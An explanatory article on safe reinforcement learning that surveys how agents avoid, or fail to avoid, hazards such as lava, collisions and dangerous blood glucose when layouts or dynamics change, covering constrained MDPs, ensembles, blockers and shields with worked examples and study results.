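# How reinforcement learning agents avoid, or fail to avoid, hazards in new and changing environments

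## Agents, hazards and changing environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its uses include game playing, robot control and the fine-tuning of language models. Some errors can do real damage, and a subfield called safe reinforcement learning studies how to limit it. Most of its methods assume a fixed environment, as Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. But real environments change, for example when a robot loses a leg or a dosing program is used on a patient who responds to insulin differently from the last one. The agent's training record alone is not enough to tell whether it will still avoid a danger that it reliably avoided before such a change.

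### A robot, a goal and a cell of lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied dangers in new environments using a five-by-five grid. One cell holds a goal, one holds lava, and a robot stands on another. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had earlier built a suite of such grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, reasoning that an agent's misbehavior has few possible explanations in a very simple world.

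The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which in this example is the positions of the robot, the goal and the lava. The robot's observation may be the whole state or only part of it, such as the three-by-three patch of floor around the robot. At each step the robot picks an action (left, right, up or down), and the dynamics, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The robot then receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava or 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, and it ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters the lava or has taken fifty steps. States, actions, dynamics and reward make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

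The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the robot chooses, usually a neural network. Early in training it is close to random, so the robot wanders, burns, and now and then stumbles on the goal. The learning algorithm then changes the network so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Many algorithms do this by way of a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given state. What they maximise is the expected sum

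$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This procedure adjusts the network until the robot's choices score well in the states it has visited, without storing a rule such as "keep off the lava". In any other state, the network still outputs a move, but it does so by extrapolating from the visited states.

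### Reward and cost

A hazard is a state, object or action that harms the agent or its surroundings. Lava is a hazard, and it is also a catastrophe because it ends the attempt. Driving too fast down a corridor is a hazard but usually not a catastrophe.

The obvious way to teach avoidance is a penalty inside the reward, like the −1 above, but this is fragile because the size of penalty needed varies from map to map. Take the reward scheme of Leike and colleagues, +50 for the goal and −1 for every step, and suppose two routes lead to the goal. The short route takes four steps and skirts the lava, with a 2% chance of slipping in at the end. The detour takes eight steps and is safe. With no penalty for lava, the short route earns 0.98 × 50 − 4 = 45 on average, and the detour earns 42. A penalty of 100 brings the short route down to 43, so the best policy still takes it and the robot falls into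 the lava one time in fifty. Only a penalty above 150 makes the detour the better choice. If the detour takes twenty steps, the penalty has to exceed 750. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that even a penalty of the right size does not help if the value function extrapolates badly.

The standard remedy is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $C(s, a)$, a number that records harm separately from reward, and a limit $d$:

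$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters lava and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, which can have several costs, each with its own limit $d_i$.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons for specifying safety separately from reward. A designer cannot know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety; a penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also does not account for the need for safety during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the same work,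 gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint instead of a fixed fine, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that adding a fixed penalty to the reward cannot always replace a constraint. The same problem arises for the lava robot if burns are limited to one per hundred trips and rewards are not discounted. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, while always taking the eight-step detour is safer than the limit requires. The best policy chooses between the two routes with equal probability, for an average reward of 43.5. No fixed penalty makes this policy the unique best choice. If the penalty is below 150, the robot should always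 take the short route, and if it is above 150, always the detour. At exactly 150 the routes tie, so every mixture of them scores equally well, including those that break the limit.

Separating costs from rewards also matters in new environments. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a cost function transfers between tasks better than a reward does. A reward for assembling one product has little bearing on the next, but "do not strike a human" applies to both. The conjecture is plausible, but it concerns the specification. A robot in a new maze can have the right cost function and still walk into lava, because its policy has to recognise the danger before it incurs any cost. The cost function can also be wrong, since it assigns no cost to a hazard that the designer left out.

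### Soft and hard constraints

The limit in the formula is soft: the robot has to meet it on average. Ninety-nine clean trips and one burn satisfy a limit of 0.01, and so does the coin toss. A hard constraint is one the agent must never break. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the strictest common version as

$$\Pr_\pi\left[\,c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi\,\right] = 1 \quad \text{at every step } h,$$

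with $\xi$ the highest cost allowed in a single step. For lava, $\xi = 0$.

A chance constraint lies between the two. It caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at least once in an episode. If entering lava ends the episode, the agent can enter it at most once, so this is equivalent to capping the expected number of entries. For a hazard that can recur, the expected number of entries is at least as large as the probability of any entry, so applying the same cap to the expected number is more cautious.

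Some methods apply safety constraints only after training, while others also apply them during training. A robot that must never touch lava, even while learning, cannot learn that lava is dangerous by touching it. It needs prior knowledge, a simulator in which touching lava does no damage, or a shield, which is a separate check that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. Kenton and colleagues assume that a simulator is available.

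### A sequence of tasks

Now let the robot work in one building after another. The grid and the four moves stay the same, but building $\tau$ has its own dynamics $p^{(\tau)}$, reward $r^{(\tau)}$, cost $C^{(\tau)}$ and limit $d^{(\tau)}$. Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning on this basis. Write $V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in task $\kappa$ from state $s$, and $V_\pi^{C,(\kappa)}(s)$ for its expected discounted cost. While training on task $\tau$, the agent should maximise $V_\pi^{(\tau)}$ subject to

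$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \ge V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,$$

$$V_\pi^{C,(\kappa)}(s) \le d^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau \text{ itself}.$$

Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the agent had when it finished task $\kappa$, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that applies only to reward. The robot must perform nearly as well in the old buildings as it once did, and it must stay within the cost limits of both the old buildings and the new one. When it returns to the first building, it may take a slightly longer route than before, but it may not exceed that building's limit on burns.

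A single policy has to meet all these conditions at once, and sometimes no policy can. Suppose a red cell is lava in one building and a doormat on the only path to the goal in another, and the robot can't tell from its observation which building it is in. Stepping on the red cell is then rewarded in one building but violates the constraint in the other. In the benchmarks that Coursey and colleagues built on this definition, tasks change abruptly and the agent is told of each change. The constraints are soft, and they point out that under hard constraints an agent must never forget a safety-critical behaviour.

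### What "unseen" can mean

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments in which each member is specified by a context. The context is a seed or set of parameters that fixes the starting state, dynamics, reward and observations for a whole episode. The agent trains in some contexts and is tested in others. In a zero-shot test, it gets no further training in the test contexts, although an agent with memory may still adjust within an episode.

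Under this definition, "unseen" can cover any context missing from training, which is too broad for questions about danger. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who claim robustness should specify which component of the interaction changed, because an agent that performs well under one change may not perform well under another. For hazards, we need to distinguish four cases.

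A known hazard may appear in a new place. For example, a robot may train on grid maps with lava in various cells, then be tested on a map with lava in a cell, or next to a goal, where no training map had it. The lava looks the same and the floor behaves the same. The difficulty depends partly on whether the test map comes from the same random generator as the training maps or falls outside that generator's range, as it would if the test map had lava in the right half of the grid and training never put it there.

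An environment's dynamics can change while its map stays the same. If the floor ices over, for example, and each move carries the robot two cells instead of one, a step towards the lava that used to stop short of it now ends in it. The robot may be unable to see the ice. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where the agent that recommends insulin cannot observe the bodily traits that make one patient's blood glucose react differently from another's.

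A known hazard may also be described differently, have a new limit or appear in a new combination. For example, the lava may be blue instead of red, or the robot may learn of it from a written warning instead of a picture. The limit may drop from one burn per hundred trips to one per thousand, so that a route that was acceptable no longer is, even though the floor is the same. (The five-component taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues includes reward but has no separate component for a cost limit.) Or a robot trained on icy floors without lava and on dry floors with it may meet ice and lava together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, where every factor has a familiar value but the combination is new.

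A hazard belongs to a new class if its cause, or the rule for avoiding it, differs from those of all the hazards in training. For example, a robot may encounter a live electric cable on the floor when no training episode contained a cable, so it has never been penalized for touching one. If it keeps away, it does so because the cable resembles something it already avoids, because it avoids unfamiliar objects in general, or because someone supplied information about the cable.

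The designer of an environment partly decides which hazards belong to the same class. In the LavaGrid environment of *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), lava on each tile stands for a different class of mistake. Red lava on one tile might represent a dog running in front of a car, and red lava on the next tile a patch of ice. The designers kept the agent from observing lava directly so that it could not generalise from one mistake to another. In the grid used by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, lava moved one cell over is the same hazard in a new place. Different classes may also look identical in a camera image. A blue cell could be lava, a known hazard in a new colour, or acid, a new class of hazard.

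### Measures

- Catastrophe rate is the share of test environments in which the agent's attempt ends in catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues count running out of time as an acceptable failure, so a robot that never moves scores a perfect zero. The rate needs the share of environments solved beside it.
- Total cost adds up every cost the agent incurs while training on a task. Coursey and colleagues divide the sum by the number of times the agent visits that task. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training.
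- The safety generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's safety in its training environments and in unseen ones. A robot that burns on 1% of training maps and 9% of new ones has a gap of eight percentage points. Kirk and colleagues warn, of the equivalent gap in reward, that a random policy is likely to score zero. A robot that burns equally often everywhere has no safety gap either.
- Forgetting is the drop in performance or safety on an earlier task after the agent has learned a later one. Coursey and colleagues take the average reward over twenty episodes from when the agent last trained on a task and subtract the average over twenty episodes when it returns. Normalised forgetting divides this by the improvement that training on the task had brought. Because both use reward, they can miss a robot that still reaches the goal quickly but has begun to cut corners near the lava;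 detecting that takes the same comparison on cost.
- Forward transfer is the benefit that earlier learning brings to a later task. When a task comes round again, Coursey and colleagues read it from negative forgetting: the robot returns to the first building and does better there than when it left.

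## Known hazards in new layouts

In the mildest test of hazard avoidance, only the map changes. Agents that never touch lava on their training maps can still walk into it on a new map.

### Why a perfect training record can mislead

On a five-by-five grid with no inner walls, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place a robot, a goal and a lava cell. An agent that trains on a hundred of these layouts sees less than 1% of them, and many different policies score perfectly on that hundred. One such policy heads for the goal and goes around the lava. Another memorizes a route for each training map. Both earn full reward in training, so the reward doesn't favor the first. On a new map, the second policy follows the route it memorized for the most similar training map, which may run through lava.

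Memorisation of this kind shows up clearly in ProcGen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. In heist, a maze game, 25 million steps of training raised the average score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels the agents did no better than random play, and the extra training did not help. These scores measure reward, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents handle danger.

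A second cause is that a trained agent rarely runs into hazards. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Kenton and colleagues used in their lava grid estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring, called the move's Q-value, and the agent takes the move with the highest one. In training it also makes some random moves, eventually on 5% of steps. With four moves to choose from, an agent beside a lava cell has roughly a one in eighty chance of stepping in by accident, and an agent on a route away from the lava has none. The network also learned from a store of only 10,000 recent steps, while training ran for a million episodes, so the many steps into lava from early training dropped out of the store long before the end. The final network has probably had little recent training on moves into lava, and none on moves from cells the agent never stood on. Because the agent always takes the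 move with the highest Q-value, a single wrongly high estimate for a move into lava is enough to send it in.

### The lava grid

Kenton and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 maps until performance on those maps converged, then tested them on new maps without further training. The agent saw the whole map in one version, while in the other it started with a three-by-three view and uncovered the rest as it moved.

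They compared the standard DQN with several modified versions. One used dropout, which switches off a random fifth of a layer's units at each training step so that the network relies less on any single unit. Another trained nine DQNs separately from different random starting weights and averaged their Q-values; a variant took a majority vote among the nine. A third added a blocker, a second network that rejects any move it predicts will end in catastrophe. The last combined the blocker with the averaged ensemble.

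The standard DQN still entered lava on some test maps after training on 1,000 maps. When it failed to reach the goal, it had often entered lava rather than harmlessly running out of time. Most of the modifications reduced catastrophes substantially, even with very few training maps. With more than 100 training maps, however, an agent with a blocker solved fewer test maps than one without. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms.

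Seeing the whole map increased the share of maps solved but left the catastrophe rate about the same. Even the three-by-three view shows any lava that the robot could step onto next, so poor visibility does not explain the catastrophes. The lava cell was in the network's input, but the network evaluated the move incorrectly.

More training maps would eventually have solved the problem in a world this small. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which 10,000 training maps were enough for perfect generalisation. They were interested in cases where a designer cannot provide that many maps, or cannot list the situations an agent will meet.

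### The blocker and the ensemble on one map

Suppose the robot stands with lava immediately to its left and the goal two cells above it. Eight of the nine networks give sensible Q-values, and one gives too high a value for moving left. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Move | Faulty network | Each of the other eight | Average of nine | Blocker's probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
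| Left (lava) | 0.95 | −0.80 | −0.61 | 0.93 |
| Up | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Down | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

An agent using only the faulty network would move left into the lava. Averaging prevents this because the eight low values for "left" outweigh the one high value, so "up" scores best. With these numbers, the average would favour the lava only if at least eight of the nine networks shared the fault, whereas a majority vote would fail with five. The average does better here because the sound networks give the lava very low values, and a vote ignores how low they are. Neither method helps much if the networks make the same mistake, which is possible because they all learned from the same maps.

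The blocker can prevent the faulty network's mistake without the other eight networks. When the network proposes "left", the blocker estimates a 0.93 probability of catastrophe and vetoes the move because this is above the threshold of 0.5. The agent then tries its next-best move, "up", which the blocker allows. If the blocker vetoes every move, the episode ends. False alarms also lead to vetoes. If the blocker had wrongly given "up" a probability of 0.6, the agent would have gone right, away from the shortest path.

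Kenton and colleagues trained the blocker after the agent, using every state and move recorded during the agent's training, each labelled by whether a catastrophe followed immediately. The blocker's training data therefore included the early burns that the DQN's small store had lost, which may be part of why it worked.

### Hazards that strike late

In the grid, harm comes exactly one step after the mistake, but the delay is longer in CoinRun, the study's second environment. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and cut the controls to six actions, which let them train in 10 million steps instead of 256 million. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and received a reward of +5 for reaching the coin and −5 for hitting lava or running out of time.

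They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly in small steps, to train five agents on each of four sets containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences. On new levels, both combinations fell into lava about as often as a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. An agent with dropout did worse than the plain agent.

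The paper attributes this to the delay between a mistake and the harm it causes. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, according to a blog post on the study by the Oxford research group OATML. The agent cannot steer in mid-air, so the mistake is the take-off, and a fatal take-off may look almost the same as a safe one a few pixels earlier. A blocker like the one used in the grid would be little use here because it learns to flag the last action before the harm, and by then the agent is falling and no other action can save it.

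The blog post adds a second explanation, that combining agents can break up a sequence of actions that only works as a whole. Suppose three of the five agents would clear a pit with a long run-up and two with a short hop from the edge. If one of the three sides with the other two for a single step, the vote flips and the combined agent jumps halfway through the run-up, which none of the five would have done alone. This does no harm in the grid, because the robot has no momentum and whether a move is good doesn't depend on earlier moves.

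Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately. The two environments also differ in the learning algorithm, the size of the ensemble and the kind of image. The rule for choosing actions may matter too. Keshari tested the same trained networks on new CoinRun levels with two such rules. They scored 5.72 on average when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. The lower score was statistically indistinguishable from that of random play, 3.28. A majority vote pushes the choice towards the most probable action, so it may have cancelled some of the benefit of having five agents.

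### Disagreement as a warning

Kenton and colleagues then asked whether the ensemble could at least tell when a catastrophe was coming, so that the agent could call for a human. From the five agents' value estimates they computed a score

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The agent requests help when the score passes a threshold. A low mean indicates that the agents expect to do badly. A large standard deviation indicates that they disagree, which tends to happen in situations unlike those in training.

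They evaluated the score on 1,000 new levels by comparing the share of catastrophes it caught with the share of false alarms. When agents had trained on 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away, including the disagreement gave clearly better predictions than using the mean alone. The advantage shrank for agents trained on more levels and for catastrophes up to ten steps away. Catastrophes were also much harder to predict over ten steps than over one, with or without the disagreement.

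The warning has limited practical value because it was most reliable one step before the catastrophe. By then a CoinRun agent is usually already in the air, and a human who took over the same controls could not save it either. A delayed hazard requires an early warning, but the disagreement added little that far ahead.

The study is early and used small networks. Its test was also lenient, because the training and test maps were separate samples from one distribution, with the same lava and the same dynamics. The failures therefore occurred under favourable conditions, and they do not measure how agents would cope with layouts of a different kind.

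### Randomly generated hazards

Later safety benchmarks generate far more varied layouts, although many do not set any aside for testing. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six environments built on the video game Doom, which the agent sees in first person. Each episode starts from a new random configuration, so a memorised route does not help. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items on a floor partly covered in lava, and the hardest level of Armament Burden has twenty acid pits in random places.

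Several hazards act with a delay. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at moving targets, and bystanders may wander into the blast area while a rocket is in flight. At the easiest level, plain PPO, which ignores harm to bystanders, eliminated about 79 targets and 41 bystanders per episode. A variant that adjusts a penalty for this harm during training eliminated 43 targets and 5 bystanders. So agents can learn to handle delayed harm when the arrangement changes every episode and training lasts 500 million steps. This suggests that delay made CoinRun harder partly because the agents had so few levels to learn from.

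The same variant stayed close to its cost limit in Volcanic Venture, but it still spent about 51 time steps per episode on lava because the limit allowed that much. When Tomilin and colleagues made any contact with lava fatal, the agents became too cautious to be useful. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that increases the penalty while cost exceeds the limit, collected about one item per episode, compared with 42 when some contact was allowed.

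These scores come from the end of training, without separate test layouts, so they don't measure the safety generalisation gap. Tomilin and colleagues also leave transfer between the six environments to future work. They note that the environments can share one set of actions and that some skills, such as moving without hitting walls, might carry over.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, tests simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Several of the tasks again have randomly placed hazards. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from camera images. The transfer experiments let the agent continue training on the harder level, so they are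 not zero-shot tests.

### Held-out roads and unfamiliar maps

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic, and tested them on scenarios whose layouts they had kept out of training. PPO-Lagrangian had catastrophic episodes in 30% of tests in easy traffic, 41% in medium and 33% in hard. An episode counted as catastrophic if its cost exceeded four times the limit, so it could include several collisions.

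To address late signals, Tetteh and Fleming use a pretrained vision-language model, which can score how well an image matches a sentence. The model compares each camera frame with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, and during training its scores raise the penalty on cost before any collision happens. The catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26% in medium traffic but did not clearly change in easy or hard traffic. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference largely to warning time, since merging cars are visible for several frames before they become dangerous, while in sparse traffic the camera seldom shows a collision coming.

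Their paper also describes two ways such a test can go wrong. MetaDrive picks a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios, 100 by default, and taking the remainder. The test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 therefore loaded scenarios 0 to 19, which overlapped with the training set. Before Tetteh and Fleming corrected this, every method had a catastrophe rate of about 40%. This suggests that the agents were far from safe on familiar roads too, and that new layouts account for only part of the 41%. The second problem arose in a racing simulator, where PPO-Lagrangian had a catastrophe rate of 2% on new tracks because the car barely moved.

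Layouts can also fall outside the range of the training generator. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), teams of three robots learned to navigate among three obstacles on a flat map, then faced more robots and more obstacles in the same space. The paper's method, which builds safety constraints into the robots' low-level control, kept them safe, while all the methods it was compared with failed to do so as the number of robots grew.

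Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) measured this effect most clearly in *Beyond Specialization*. They trained a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner on maps from four generators: open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and a mixed set assembled from tiles that included warehouses and caverns. The robot and its dynamics stayed the same throughout, and the hazard was always a collision with a wall or an obstacle, which ended the episode. They then ran each policy on 1,000 test maps from each generator. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over three training runs.

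| Trained on | Open maps | Mazes | Passages | Mixed tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open maps | 0.5 | 96.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Mazes | 9.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 17.4 |
| Passages | 6.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| Mixed tiles | 1.3 | 18.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| All four | 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The policy trained on open maps was almost perfectly safe on new open maps but crashed in nearly every maze. The generator supplied new training maps every million steps for 100 million steps, but they varied little in structure. The policy probably failed in mazes because a robot on open ground can head roughly straight for the goal and swerve around obstacles, while in a maze the straight line usually runs into a wall. The policy trained on mazes transferred much better, with collisions in 9.4% of open maps.

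Training on all four generators reduced the average collision rate to 2.2%, with little loss of safety on any one kind of map. This policy still failed to reach the goal in about a quarter of maze runs, mostly because it ran out of time, which often means a robot is stuck in a dead end. When Jestel and colleagues gave the robot directions along the next two and a half metres of a planned route, its overall success rate rose from 90% to 99%. Those directions came from a conventional path planner, which needs a map of the building.

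## Known hazards under changed dynamics

A robot on a new map still moves as it did in training. But if the dynamics change, a wall in a familiar place can become dangerous from much further away.

### The moving safety boundary

A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed $v$ stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Suppose an agent trained on dry roads, with a friction of 0.8, has learned to start braking 10 metres before an obstacle. At 10 m/s it needs about 6.4 metres and stops with room to spare. On an icy road with a friction of 0.2, it needs 25.5 metres. If it keeps to its 10-metre margin, it hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s.

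The formula marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states, since a car with less room than $d$ will crash whatever the agent does. At 10 m/s, this boundary is 19 metres farther from the obstacle on ice than on the dry road, so a car 15 metres away can stop on the dry road but not on ice. Ice also changes which actions are safe. At 26 metres, the agent can hold its speed for almost two more seconds on the dry road, but on ice it has to brake fully at once.

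The hazard and its penalty are the same on dry and icy roads, and the agent's observations may be too. If it sees only position and speed, it cannot tell the roads apart until it brakes, so it starts braking at the same point on both. To avoid crashing on ice, it needs either a margin wide enough for the worst road it could meet, which makes it needlessly slow on dry roads, or a way to find out about the ice in time.

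### Insulin for unfamiliar patients

In their diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues measured how a change in dynamics affects trained agents. The hazards are blood glucose below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia) and above 180 mg/dL (hyperglycaemia). These limits are the same for every patient, but patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it. A dose that brings one patient back into range can therefore push another below it.

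The study used 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The simulator can model each patient with type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, type 2 and a pump, or type 2 without a pump. Every five minutes the agent receives 14 numbers, including a glucose reading and the amount of insulin still active, and recommends an insulin dose and an amount of food.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag), TRPO-Lag and RCPO adjust a penalty for safety violations, and the others restrict or correct the updates to the policy. For each combination of age group and diabetes type, the researchers used each algorithm to train a policy on one patient, then tested it on the other nine without further training. The table gives time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

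| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms kept the unseen patients in the safe range 8 to 13 percentage points less of the time than the training patient. For CPO, this amounts to about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. All seven kept the training patient in range more than 80% of the time, but none did so with the unseen patients. The best and worst of the seven differed by less than 7 points on the training patient, so the change of patient mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PCPO showed no such gap between patients, but it did badly with all of them,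 so this reflects failed training rather than a robust policy.

Training on a single patient makes this a severe test. The agent had no reason to learn that patients differ or how to recognise a sensitive one from glucose readings. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate settings where patient data are scarce, but training on several patients might well narrow the gap. Episodes also grew from one day in training to seven in testing, which gave errors more time to build up. The extra length probably does not explain the gap on its own, because an appendix indicates that the training patient's scores also come from seven-day episodes.

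### What a shield has to know

A shield has to predict what an action will do before allowing or blocking it. Classic shields base this prediction on known dynamics. If those dynamics are out of date, the shield fails along with the policy. For example, a shield designed for dry roads will allow braking at 10 metres on ice.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for environments with unknown dynamics. The shield learns a set of possible transition probabilities from data and allows only behaviour that is safe under all of them. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence during and after learning, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the estimates improve. But the guarantee covers only the environment that produced the data, so it no longer applies if the dynamics later change, for example when a road freezes.

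The shield in the diabetes study adjusts its predictions to each patient. Its forecaster learned a set of basic glucose patterns from 15 simulated days of records per age group. For a new patient, it finds the weighted mix of patterns that best fits that patient's records, without retraining.

1. The policy gives a probability to each combination of insulin dose and meal size.
2. The shield reads the current glucose level. Below 60 mg/dL it calls for rescue carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, and suppresses insulin without consulting the forecast. Between 60 and 80 it pauses the forecast check, because small errors there can trigger repeated and unnecessary rescue meals.
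3. At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
4. It flags a pair if the forecast drops below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
5. It subtracts a fixed amount (5, 10 or 15) from the log-probability of each flagged pair and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The agent then picks its action from the new probabilities.

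Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 60% to a large dose and 40% to a small one, and blood glucose is forecast to dip to 74 mg/dL after the large dose. That is above the clinical limit of 70 but below the shield's threshold of 80, so the shield flags the large dose. A penalty of 5 divides the odds of that dose by about 148, which lowers its probability to 1%.

### The guarantee and its assumption

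The 10-point margin between 70 and 80 is the basis of a probabilistic guarantee. Write $\hat G_\tau$ for the forecast glucose at time $\tau$ and $G_\tau$ for the true value. The assumption is that, for any action, the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ over the whole forecast period:

$$\Pr\left[\max_\tau\left(\hat G_\tau - G_\tau\right) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

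If the shield's lower threshold is $70 + \varepsilon$, any action it approves keeps glucose at or above 70 throughout that period with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This is because the forecast for an approved action is at least $70 + \varepsilon$ at every point, and with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the true value is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the forecast. A threshold of 80 means that $\varepsilon$ is 10.

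The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. In the main accuracy test, the root-mean-square error over two hours was 4.4 mg/dL, less than half the margin of 10. But an appendix breaks down the errors on an unseen test set by age and diabetes type, and the average error was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. For those five groups, the assumption could hold with high probability only if nearly all the errors were underestimates, which seems unlikely. Fitting the forecast to the individual patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

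The implemented shield is also less strict than the one the theorem assumes. It leaves flagged actions a small probability, does not check doses outside the candidate list, and turns off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the clinical limit. The measured results are better evidence that the shield works than the theorem's guarantee is.

### What the shield changed

The shield helped most with type 2 patients who had a pump. It raised time in range on unseen patients by 13.5 percentage points for CPO, to 95%, and by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag, to 93%. With type 1 patients, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO, which had the lowest scores without the shield, lost a fraction of a point. Kwon and colleagues point out that the shield chooses among actions the policy already favours, so it can do little to improve a poor policy.

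Results were less even for type 2 patients without a pump. CRPO gained 11.8 points, but RCPO and TRPO-Lag gained less than one. Glucose also became more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, with the standard deviation, as a percentage of the mean, rising by 4 to 6 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly, and consider it an acceptable trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows. Consistent with this explanation, the rate of hypoglycaemic events under PPO-Lag fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while the hyperglycaemic rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

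The study also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules modelled on those in commercial insulin pumps, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. For CPO with type 1 patients, the two shields compare as follows.

| | Hypoglycaemic events (%) | Hyperglycaemic events (%) | Time in range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 12.4 | 0.3 | 81.7 |
| Fixed rules | 1.8 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
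| Forecasting shield | 5.5 | 0.2 | 86.9 |

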